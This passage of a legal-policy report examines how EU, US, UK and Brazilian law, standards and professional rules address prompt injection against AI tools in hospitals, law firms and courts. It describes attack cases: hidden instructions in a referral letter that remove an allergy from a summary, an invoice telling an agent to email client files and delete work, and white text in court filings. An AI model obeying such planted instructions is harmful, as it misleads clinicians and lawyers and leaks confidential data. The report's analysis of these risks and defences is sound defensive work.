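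So far, only one standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, has completed this process. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the provider's product resists attack. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, says the standard was adopted on July 12, 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on October 19.

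| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft from May 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began August 4, 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began August 4, 2026 |

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), names prompt injection and defines the indirect kind as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes. It also counts tampering with the documents a tool retrieves as data poisoning, whereas Article 15 mentions only training data. The draft's broader definition would cover a false document planted in the hospital assistant's reference store.

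The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, red teaming, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It covers threats to generative models in about a page, roughly half the space it gives to data poisoning. Its drafters accept that nobody can eliminate all the risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility helps toolmakers that rent a hosted model and cannot retrain it, but it lets them argue for weaker protection.

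The nurse's note falls outside the draft's definition, which requires an attacker. It would belong in the robustness standard, which a different working group is writing. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives August 2026 as the start of work on both the robustness and accuracy standards. Two groups are therefore working on the same weakness on different timetables.

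The public consultation on the cybersecurity draft ran until July 15, 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The final version could come quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if the consultation goes well. In that case, the drafters leave the comments for the next version, so a known gap could remain in a standard that already gives companies legal protection.

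Acceptance criteria in a harmonised standard would largely settle what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who writes the standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make that development more transparent.

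If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements, the AI Act treats it as also meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Makers of medical devices can't use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### What medical device law already requires

The security requirements in the EU's Medical Device Regulation already apply. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, manage its risks, including those to information security, and verify and validate the software. They must protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop the devices working as intended. They must also specify the IT security measures that a hospital needs to run the software.

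The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national authorities, published cybersecurity guidance in 2019. Like FDA's guidance, it is non-binding and recommends security testing such as fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing. It predates today's language-model tools and does not cover prompt injection.

The rule on unauthorised access offers little protection against the hidden line in the referral letter, because the intruder broke into the outside clinic's computers and the letter then reached the assistant by the normal route. The broader duty to manage information security risks does apply, but a maker must first recognise the letter as a risk. Article 15 is more specific because it covers attempts to alter a system's outputs, whether or not anyone gained access to it.

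In June 2025 the Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance on how the two laws apply together. It treats them as complementary and lets makers put the evidence for both into one set of technical documentation and one quality system. A maker could add prompt injection to the risk file it already keeps for the device. The guidance predates the Omnibus, so makers should take the dates from the newer law.

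The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to use its new power to lift AI Act requirements where product law already has equivalent ones. It must do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the AI Act, and these acts must not reduce overall protection. Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend to six.

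The case for disapplying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements looks weak. The Omnibus itself lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the AI-specific risks that the AI Act addresses without duplicating product law. The Medical Device Regulation has general language on information security but nothing as specific as Article 15(5) on poisoned data or deceptive inputs. The case for cutting duplicate paperwork on quality management is better.

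The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Article 15 does not apply directly to products in Section B, so device law would need its own requirements for AI. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, but it left medical devices in Section A. Parliament and the Council must both approve the device proposal, and until they do, device makers have to plan for Article 15. If the proposal is adopted, protection against hidden instructions will depend on how closely the new device rules follow Article 15(5).

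### The UK's approach

The AI Act does not apply to devices sold only in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software there under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. The regulations require makers to manage risks and validate software, but they contain no equivalent of Article 15's list of attacks. The MHRA has approached AI mainly through guidance and experiments. Its reform programme for software and AI, launched in 2021, includes work on cybersecurity. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, in which makers and regulators test ways of producing evidence about AI devices. In September 2025 the UK set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare. This approach can adapt faster than legislation, but it gives a hospital less to rely on if a maker has never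 tested for hidden instructions. A British maker that sells the assistant in the EU will still have to meet the AI Act.

### Was the delay justified?

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the standards were originally due in April 2025, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, at the risk of a fine. Large companies can pay lawyers and testers to make that guess, but a small toolmaker may spend heavily on the wrong tests or stay out of the market.

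Device makers also complained of duplicated duties. They already have a quality system, a risk file and an outside assessor, and the AI Act adds requirements in each area. This is a reason to combine the paperwork, which the Act already allowed before the Omnibus. It is a weaker reason to delay Article 15 for an extra year, because the article's protection against attacks is what device law duplicates least.

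The delay leaves a gap of 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, and a longer one for systems that go on sale before the new dates and aren't changed afterwards. Meanwhile, attackers can use methods that researchers have already published. The missing standards don't fully justify the delay, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the FDA already asks device makers for threat models and penetration tests without a finished standard on prompt injection. EU lawmakers could have kept the basic duty to look for such attacks and postponed only the fines.

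The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will apply even if the robustness standard is late again. Until then, the general security duties in device law give patients some protection. Litigants have less, because no comparable product law covers the tools that judges use to summarise arguments. Lawyers in Brazil have already tried to manipulate such tools with hidden text.

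## Duties of hospitals and clinicians who use the tools

Many tools that take notes or summarise records are not medical devices, so a hospital may buy one that no regulator has examined. Much of the responsibility then falls on the hospital and its clinicians. In the US, their duties come from health privacy law, state law and negligence law, supplemented by non-binding accreditation guidance. Privacy law contains the most specific security duties, but it protects patients' data, not the quality of their treatment.

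### What the HIPAA Security Rule protects

The Security Rule is a binding regulation under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and their business associates, which are contractors that handle patient data for them. A toolmaker that receives patient data from a hospital is generally a business associate, whether or not its product is a medical device. If the toolmaker passes the data to a company that hosts the model, that company is usually a business associate too.

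Each of these organisations must carry out a risk analysis, an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic health information it holds. It must then reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. The rule does not mention prompt injection, but an analysis that left out a hospital's AI assistant would be hard to defend as thorough.

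If a hidden line in a letter makes the hospital's assistant send a patient's records to a stranger, that is a threat to confidentiality, and the hospital's analysis should have covered it. The missing penicillin allergy fits the rule less well. The rule defines integrity to mean that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authorisation. The intruder altered the letter on the outside clinic's computers, which the clinic has to protect, and the hospital's own record still lists the allergy.

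The rule barely addresses whether a summary is clinically wrong. A lawyer could argue that the summary is also health information and that the intruder corrupted it, but there was never a correct version to alter. The argument would also fail if the assistant had left out the allergy through an ordinary error.

A security team that follows only the Security Rule might therefore stop after adding controls against leaks, which would not restore the allergy missing from the summary.

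The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the HIPAA rule. In June, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but a patient's lawyer may cite the rule as evidence of what a careful hospital would do.

### The delayed update

In January 2025, HHS published a proposal to overhaul the Security Rule. It would require vulnerability scans at least every six months and a penetration test at least once a year. It would not require testers to try hidden instructions, but a hospital that already pays for an annual test could ask them to.

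The proposal is still pending. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it among its long-term actions. The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, as Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports. There is also pressure to act: Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) points to the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest breach of health data in US history. Until HHS finishes, the existing rule applies, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes. (The HIPAA rule covered by GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* on December 3, 2026 is a separate update, to the Privacy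 Rule.)

The proposal also leaves some standards undefined. It would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) criticises this gap. The association, which represents makers of electronic record systems, wants HHS to name as a source the voluntary cybersecurity practices that the government and the health sector developed under a 2015 law. That would clarify the duties on passwords and encryption, but the main documents on those practices date from 2023, so they are unlikely to help much with hidden instructions.

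### What the hospital accreditor recommends

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, covers tools for clinical documentation, scheduling and billing as well as diagnosis, so it applies to many products that FDA does not regulate.

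The guidance recommends that hospitals put named people in charge of AI and ask vendors how they tested their tools. Hospitals should also encrypt patient data, scan regularly for vulnerabilities and reserve the right to audit vendors. When an AI tool contributes to harm or a near miss, the hospital should report it confidentially to an independent body that can share the lessons.

None of this mentions prompt injection, data poisoning or adversarial attacks. The questions for vendors concern validation, bias and known limitations, so a hospital could ask all of them without learning whether anyone had tested the assistant on a letter that contained hidden text.

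The advice on monitoring could also mislead a hospital. It recommends frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions but only periodic checks on tools that "simply help" with documentation. The hospital assistant only writes text, but physicians prescribe based on it. Under the guidance, hospitals should first consider how close a tool is to care decisions and what could go wrong, and by that test the assistant needs frequent checks.

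The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals, supported by playbooks from the Coalition for Health AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not validate individual products. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate while using an assistant that follows hidden instructions.

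The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on security, addresses attacks more directly. In June 2026, it published a guide to governing AI security that covers data poisoning and adversarial attacks (Health Sector Coordinating Council, 2026). The American Hospital Association has promoted the guide to hospitals and vendors. The council's earlier *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) recommends security attestations from vendors and warns that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated vendor lists. A hospital cannot assess the risk of a summariser if it doesn't know that a supplier added one in a software update.

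### State laws and Utah's waiver

Some states regulate how clinicians use AI. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read them. Both laws rely on human review, and neither requires testing the AI against attacks.

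Utah has gone further in letting AI take clinical steps. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that test AI under supervision. Doctronic, a telehealth company, obtained a waiver to let its AI renew prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

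The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

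Physician review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In the third phase, a single manipulated renewal would have at least a 90% chance of being left out of the monthly sample, although a pharmacist or an automatic alert might still catch it. The earlier phases offer limited reassurance because they mainly measure how often physicians agree with the AI on ordinary requests. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's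 own physicians.

The agreement's cybersecurity clause requires protection against data leaks and checks that nobody has tampered with the software, but it does not require adversarial testing of the model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, mentions an outside red-teaming report that found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office thinks the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", but this does not address the report's concern, because an attacker is not a typical user. The hard stops on controlled drugs address it better if they work outside the model. However, the approved list still includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

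On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, although nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office by then. They also objected that the board had heard about the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, replying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase but not for the third. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

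Under the waiver, the state will not discipline physicians for relying on the AI if they are only the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic remains "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The company also has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026).

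### When a careful clinician misses an attack

Most clinicians have no such waiver, and a patient injured after a manipulated summary may sue them for negligence. A physician could defend the claim with this argument:

1. A clinician must use reasonable care.
2. Reasonable care includes checking what an AI tool produces.
3. A hidden instruction may leave no visible trace.
4. A clinician can therefore check the output, miss the attack and not be at fault.

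Clinicians have a well-established duty of reasonable care. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the injury. The law does not require clinicians to prevent every bad outcome.

How much checking this involves is less clear. One traditional test in negligence law treats a person as careless for skipping a precaution if

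$$B < P \times L$$

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Courts in malpractice cases usually look to professional practice instead, but the comparison is still useful. Opening an allergy list takes seconds and can prevent a death. Rereading 300 pages to verify every line of a summary could take hours, and the hospital would have no reason to buy the assistant. Professional practice is a poor guide for now because physicians are still forming habits around these tools. If most of them stopped opening the original record, a defendant could point to that as normal practice, though a court might still find it careless.

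A physician can catch an error even when the attack that caused it is invisible. Clark's *Addressing the Vectors for Attack on Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers changed a few pixels in a photograph of a harmless mole. People could not see the difference, but the model classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. A dermatologist can catch that error by looking at the mole itself. Similarly, a physician who opens the patient's record will see the allergy, even if the instruction in the letter is white text on a white background.

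So the conclusion holds only when a reasonable check would have missed both the error and the attack. Such a check might miss the error if a summary left out a bad reaction to an anaesthetic that appeared once, years ago, in a long record. It might also miss the error if the physician checked the summary by asking the same assistant for its evidence, because an attack can distort that evidence too, as it did in the surgical video experiments.

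The physician in the penicillin case would probably lose. Physicians were asking about allergies before prescribing penicillin long before they had AI, and neither the patient's answer nor the allergy list depends on the assistant.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The physician skipped a quick check that would have revealed the allergy | The physician, and usually the hospital if it employs the physician |
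| A reasonable check would have missed the error, but the hospital had ignored known risks when it chose or set up the tool | The hospital |
| The maker knew of a serious weakness and neither reduced it nor warned customers | Possibly the maker, depending on state law and the contract |
| Everyone except the attacker took reasonable care | The patient, unless the attacker can be found and can pay |

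More than one party can be at fault, and the outside clinic may share the blame if it left its computers badly protected. The table is a prediction because, as JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes, courts have not settled how liability works when AI takes part in care. Industry guidance may matter in court even though it is voluntary, because a patient's lawyer could ask why a hospital never asked its vendor about adversarial attacks after its own industry had published a guide on them. That argument is stronger against a hospital with a security team than against a physician who has never heard of prompt injection.

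Patients fare worst in the last row. Negligence law compensates people for harm caused by someone's fault, so a patient may get nothing if the physician, hospital and toolmaker all acted reasonably.

### The dispute between providers and developers

*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says it is unclear who in the US should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. Healthcare provider groups have since asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, as Vaidya (2026) reported in October in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. In comments on FDA's August discussion paper, the groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

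This argument is strong for attack testing. A maker can test its assistant once against thousands of hidden instructions, and every customer benefits. A rural clinic has neither the staff nor the system access to do the same, and having every hospital repeat the work would be wasteful.

Makers should test their products under the conditions they advertise, but there are good reasons not to make them liable for everything. They don't control how customers use their products, including whether a hospital lets the assistant write to the medical record, and only the clinician can examine the patient. A maker that had to pay for every bad outcome might also have to insure against careless users, and would probably pass the cost on to hospitals.

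The case for sharing the duties depends on what each party can do. The maker should test the tool against attacks and tell customers about the weaknesses that remain. The hospital should control which documents come in, keep the originals, and give clinicians time to check the facts that could kill a patient if wrong. The clinician should make those checks. The Joint Commission's guidance supports part of this division, since it recommends that, before signing a contract, hospitals and vendors discuss who will monitor the tool.

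Doctronic has accepted more responsibility than one would expect from the makers' reply, but it develops the AI and also provides the care, so it had no separate hospital to share that responsibility with. A company that only sells software has more reason to resist accepting similar responsibility.

The FDA could not fully resolve the dispute even if it sided with the providers. It can set requirements for device makers, but courts decide malpractice claims under state law, and many note-taking and summarising tools are not devices. For those tools, much depends on the contract. A large hospital system can demand the results of attack tests and a promise to cover losses, while a small clinic may have to accept the maker's standard terms.

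## Duties of lawyers and courts that use the tools

No authority has to approve the contract reviewer before a law firm buys it, because the rules of legal practice apply mostly to lawyers rather than to their software. Lawyers must do competent work and keep clients' secrets whatever software they choose, and they answer to a bar, a regulator or a court if they fail. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (Conley, 2025) describes such ethical duties as the main tool for regulating American lawyers' use of generative AI.

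### Four American duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that binds lawyers only once their state adopts it, usually through its highest court. Ethics opinions apply the rules to new situations. They are normally advisory, so a lawyer who ignores one has not automatically broken a rule, but a disciplinary board may well interpret the rule as the opinion does.

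Four of the rules matter for a tool under attack:

- Rule 1.1 requires competence. A comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
- Rule 1.6 requires confidentiality, including reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information.
- Rule 5.1 requires managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules.
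- Rule 5.3 extends supervision to people who are not lawyers, including outside vendors.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), competence requires a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, but not expertise. In its more detailed *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the State Bar of California expects lawyers to understand a tool's material risks before they deploy it, including how it retrieves documents and how it commonly fails, and to reassess it as the model changes.

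Opinion 512 suggests that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts, and found its summaries accurate, may not need to check every later contract by hand. That is sensible for ordinary errors, which a sample can reveal, but it could hurt the contract reviewer's users. A hidden instruction affects only the contract that contains it, so a tool could pass the test and still mislead the lawyer about the next draft. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises the two bodies' advice more generally as incomplete, imprecise or incorrect.

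Confidentiality matters most for agents that can send information out. LLRX's *Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an invoice containing instructions for an agent to find a client's letters, email them to a stranger and delete the working files. Under a comment to Rule 1.6, which the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) quotes in full, unauthorised access is not a violation if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. *Prompt Injection* therefore overstates the rule when it argues that the duty of confidentiality depends on the result and not on the mechanism. Reasonableness depends on factors such as the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure, and the cost and difficulty of further safeguards. JOLT Digest adds that a lawyer may need a client's informed consent when stronger security is hard to find or afford.

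California's guidance is stricter about agents. Lawyers there must not let an agent autonomously send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. A firm that followed the guidance would probably stop the theft in LLRX's example even if the model followed the instructions in the invoice.

State bars disagree about what supervision means for software. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) compares AI to a non-lawyer assistant. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, on agents that talk to prospective clients, applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the agent rather than the agent itself, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Oregon's reading fits attacks on models better, because a partner can teach a paralegal to ignore instructions from the other side, but nobody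 can reliably teach a model to do so. The partner can still ask the vendor how it screens documents and how it limits what the tool can do.

### Do the opinions mention attacks?

None of the opinions from the ABA, Washington, Alabama and California mentions prompt injection or requires lawyers to test a tool against attack. The ABA's Opinion 512 comes fairly close in its general advice on security. It tells lawyers to look into a tool's security measures and warns that the tool's servers may attract cyberattacks. Washington asks lawyers to evaluate a product's "technical safeguards", but its one example of a lawyer using AI to analyse a contract is about overbilling.

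The Alabama bar reprints ten proposed commandments for legal agents by the lawyer Steven Cordero. Under the first, an agent shall accept prompts only from the attorney. An agent that obeyed this rule would be immune to indirect prompt injection, but no vendor can promise that, and the bar warns that built-in values won't ensure compliance. More usefully, the bar advises lawyers to ask vendors about safeguards and audit trails before deploying an agent.

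Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI* (2026) lists guidance from 17 US jurisdictions as of July. Its summaries cover understanding the tool, protecting confidential information, checking output and billing honestly. None mentions attacks, but the summaries are short, and the full documents could mention them in passing.

California may soon change its rules as well as its guidance. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to Rule 1.6 under which a lawyer can "reveal" a secret by exposing it to a technological system that creates a substantial risk of misuse. The lawyer would have to consider the system's security and whether outsiders could access it. Exposing a secret to a badly protected agent could therefore be a confidentiality problem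 even if nothing leaks. The second round of comments on the proposal closed on August 6, 2026, and the amendments will not take effect unless the state's Supreme Court approves them.

### England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates firms as well as individual solicitors. Its binding codes require competent service, confidentiality and supervision, much like the American rules, and also require firms to identify and manage all material risks to their business. The codes do not mention prompt injection, but the duty to manage risk covers hidden instructions more naturally than a duty of individual competence does, because the risk is hard to dismiss as immaterial when a firm feeds opponents' documents into a model.

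When a legal service is built around AI, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises the firm rather than the tool. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which uses a language model to help recover small debts, on the basis that named solicitors would be accountable for the output.

The Bar Standards Board sets the binding rules for barristers. The Bar Council, which represents the profession, has published guidance on generative AI since January 2024. The guidance is not binding in itself. It warns about invented material, bias and confidential data, and leaves barristers responsible for what they use.

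Judges have received the clearest warning. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) defines "white text" as text that people cannot see but computers can detect, and explains that it can carry hidden instructions to a language model. This warning was new in the October 31, 2025 update, according to Hogan Lovells. The guidance treats white text, like deepfakes, as a kind of fake material. Its remedy is that judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name, according to the passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*.

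Judges who are personally responsible have a reason to be careful, but that doesn't help them find hidden text. The definition also leaves out instructions in ordinary visible prose, which can work just as well, as LLRX points out. A judge who learned only about white text might trust a 200-page bundle because a search for hidden characters found nothing.

### Court rules on filings and evidence

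American court rules on AI mostly respond to invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Above the Law reports that fake citations and sanctions for them have both increased since. In June 2026, Connecticut began to treat a signature on a filing as a statement that the signer has independently verified any citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, according to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* reports that New York's AI rule for its courts, Part 161, took effect on June 1.

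Checking citations does little to stop an attack. A manipulated summary of a contract can quote only real clauses and still leave out the one that matters. Judge Spader recognised this gap in the *Elliott* case, where a litigant hid instructions to AI in court filings. In the decision, as quoted by Berman, the judge wrote that the danger of invented citations "looks at what comes out of the machine", whereas Elliott had corrupted what went in. The judge therefore relied on the duty of candour and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from the state courts of Minas Gerais in Brazil, similarly treats invented citations as negligence and hidden prompts as deliberate procedural fraud.

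Policies on courts' own use of AI have a similar emphasis. California requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on confidentiality, bias and accuracy. The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Neither requires courts to test their tools with hostile filings.

Judge Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision about the Parauapebas petition. That decision reproduces the hidden command, so the judge gave Gemini a document containing an order addressed to AI. Nothing suggests that this affected the translation, but it shows how hard it is for a court to keep such text away from its tools entirely.

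Brazilian courts have gone further. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, describes a 2025 technical note from the state court of Rondônia that recommends detailed logs, conversion of filings to plain text, and vulnerability tests before the court approves a system. In July 2026 the state court of Acre endorsed the Minas Gerais note and a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026). But Sagin found no public evidence that the tool used by the state court of Mato Grosso filters invisible text, and concluded that the court's protection comes mainly from human review, logs and staff training.

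In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule of Evidence 707, which would cover machine-generated output offered as evidence without an expert witness. The output would have to meet the reliability test in Rule 702 if an expert giving the same evidence would have had to meet it. That test requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

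Rule 707 would not apply to the contract reviewer's advice to its own firm. It could matter if a party offered an AI-generated chronology at trial. The opponent could ask whether the underlying documents contained instructions to the model, and whether anyone had checked for them. The proposed text doesn't require that check, but a judge could reasonably treat it as part of reliable application.

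### Does competence already require guarding against attacks?

One could argue that the profession needs no new rule because a competent lawyer already has to guard against attacks on the tools they use. This argument assumes that lawyers must know the relevant risks of their tools, that attack is one of those risks, and that reasonable precautions exist and lawyers can judge them.

The comment to Rule 1.1 and the state opinions give good support for a duty to know a tool's risks. The comment only tells lawyers what they "should" do, however, and a reasonable understanding arguably need not include every way a tool can fail. Washington's opinion quotes a writer who warns that competence does not mean "perfection, expertise, or paranoia". But lawyers need little knowledge to understand that a tool might follow instructions in the other side's draft, because this is a basic fact about how the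 product works.

Whether attack counts as a relevant risk depends on the date and the kind of work. A lawyer who had read every opinion discussed above could still have missed prompt injection, and Judge Spader wrote that the court had hardly imagined it when it drafted its AI rule. It would be hard to fault a small firm for overlooking it in 2024. Overlooking it is harder to excuse by December 2026, because Brazilian courts have punished several lawyers for prompt injection and Spader has warned the bar about opponents' productions, witness statements and expert reports. An opponent has an obvious reason to mislead a tool that reviews contracts, but few people would bother to attack one that formats a firm's invoices.

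Some precautions take little effort. Sagin suggests selecting all the text in a PDF and pasting it into a plain editor, which reveals white text in about five seconds. Bush and Gray recommend comparing the page as it appears with the text a computer extracts from it. They caution that a mismatch can be innocent, since scanned documents often contain a hidden text layer for searching.

LLRX objects that no defence is reliable, and offers some arithmetic. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

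$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If defences stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attacks, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attacks succeeds is about 63%. But each attack in this calculation is a hostile document, and few firms are likely to receive 10,000 of those. With ten hostile documents and defences that stop 99% of them, the chance is still about 10%. That's too high for an agent that can email client files, but precautions are still worthwhile. The rules require reasonable efforts, and a five-second check can be reasonable even though it misses instructions in visible prose.

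Sagin also suggests telling the model to treat the document only as material to analyse, and calls this simple but effective. That looks optimistic, because the style of a text easily overrode its label in experiments by Ye and colleagues.

The weakest assumption is that lawyers can judge the precautions. For example, sources disagree about whether optical character recognition (OCR), which reads a page as a picture, keeps out hidden text. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* assures customers that its legal assistant CoCounsel avoids this kind of injection because it processes imported Word and PDF files through OCR. Sagin agrees that OCR on an image of the page does not pick up invisible text, but Bush and Gray write that white or tiny text can remain visible to OCR. The answer probably depends on the text's color and size, since pure white letters on a white page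 disappear from an image while very pale or very small ones may survive. OCR also does not stop an instruction printed in normal type. A solo practitioner could not be expected to work this out from a product page.

Washington and California say that lawyers who cannot evaluate a tool should get technical help. California adds that reasonable efforts to protect secrets require more than trusting general marketing assurances. A solo practitioner may not be able to afford the security consultant that a large firm can hire. Alabama recognises that their resources differ but applies the same duties to both.

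A lawyer without a consultant can still run a crude test by hiding an instruction in an old contract and checking whether the tool's report changes. LLRX likewise recommends testing with adversarial documents. If the tool follows the instruction, it is vulnerable to hidden text, but a failed attempt shows only that one trick didn't work.

The argument supports a modest duty for lawyers who use AI on an opponent's documents. They should know about hidden instructions, screen for them, ask the vendor about them and read the important material themselves. The argument doesn't yet support a duty to commission adversarial testing, which no American opinion discussed here requires.

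### Is planting the text misconduct?

In the contract reviewer case, the rules that apply to the hidden text about the indemnity depend on who planted it.

| Who planted it, and where | Main rules |
|---|---|
| A lawyer, in a court filing | Candour to the court (3.3), fairness to the opponent (3.4), dishonesty (8.4(c)), harm to the administration of justice (8.4(d)), court sanctions |
| A litigant without a lawyer, in a court filing | Court rules on good faith and the court's inherent authority |
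| A lawyer, in a draft contract | Truthfulness to others (4.1), dishonesty (8.4(c)), the law of fraud |
| A business, in a draft contract | The law of fraud, and possibly of unfair competition or computer access |

Rule 3.3 does not apply to the indemnity because no court is involved. If the other side's lawyer planted the text, the natural charge against that lawyer is dishonesty under Rule 8.4(c). In England, a solicitor must not mislead clients, the court "or others", or be complicit when a client does so.

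It would be unconvincing for the lawyer to reply that the indemnity was in plain sight and that an instruction to a machine is not a statement to anyone. The text was there to make the client's own lawyer receive a false description, and Spader treated the hiding itself as evidence of malicious purpose. The lawyer would have a better defence if a client or an old template had supplied the text and the lawyer had forwarded the draft without knowing it was there.

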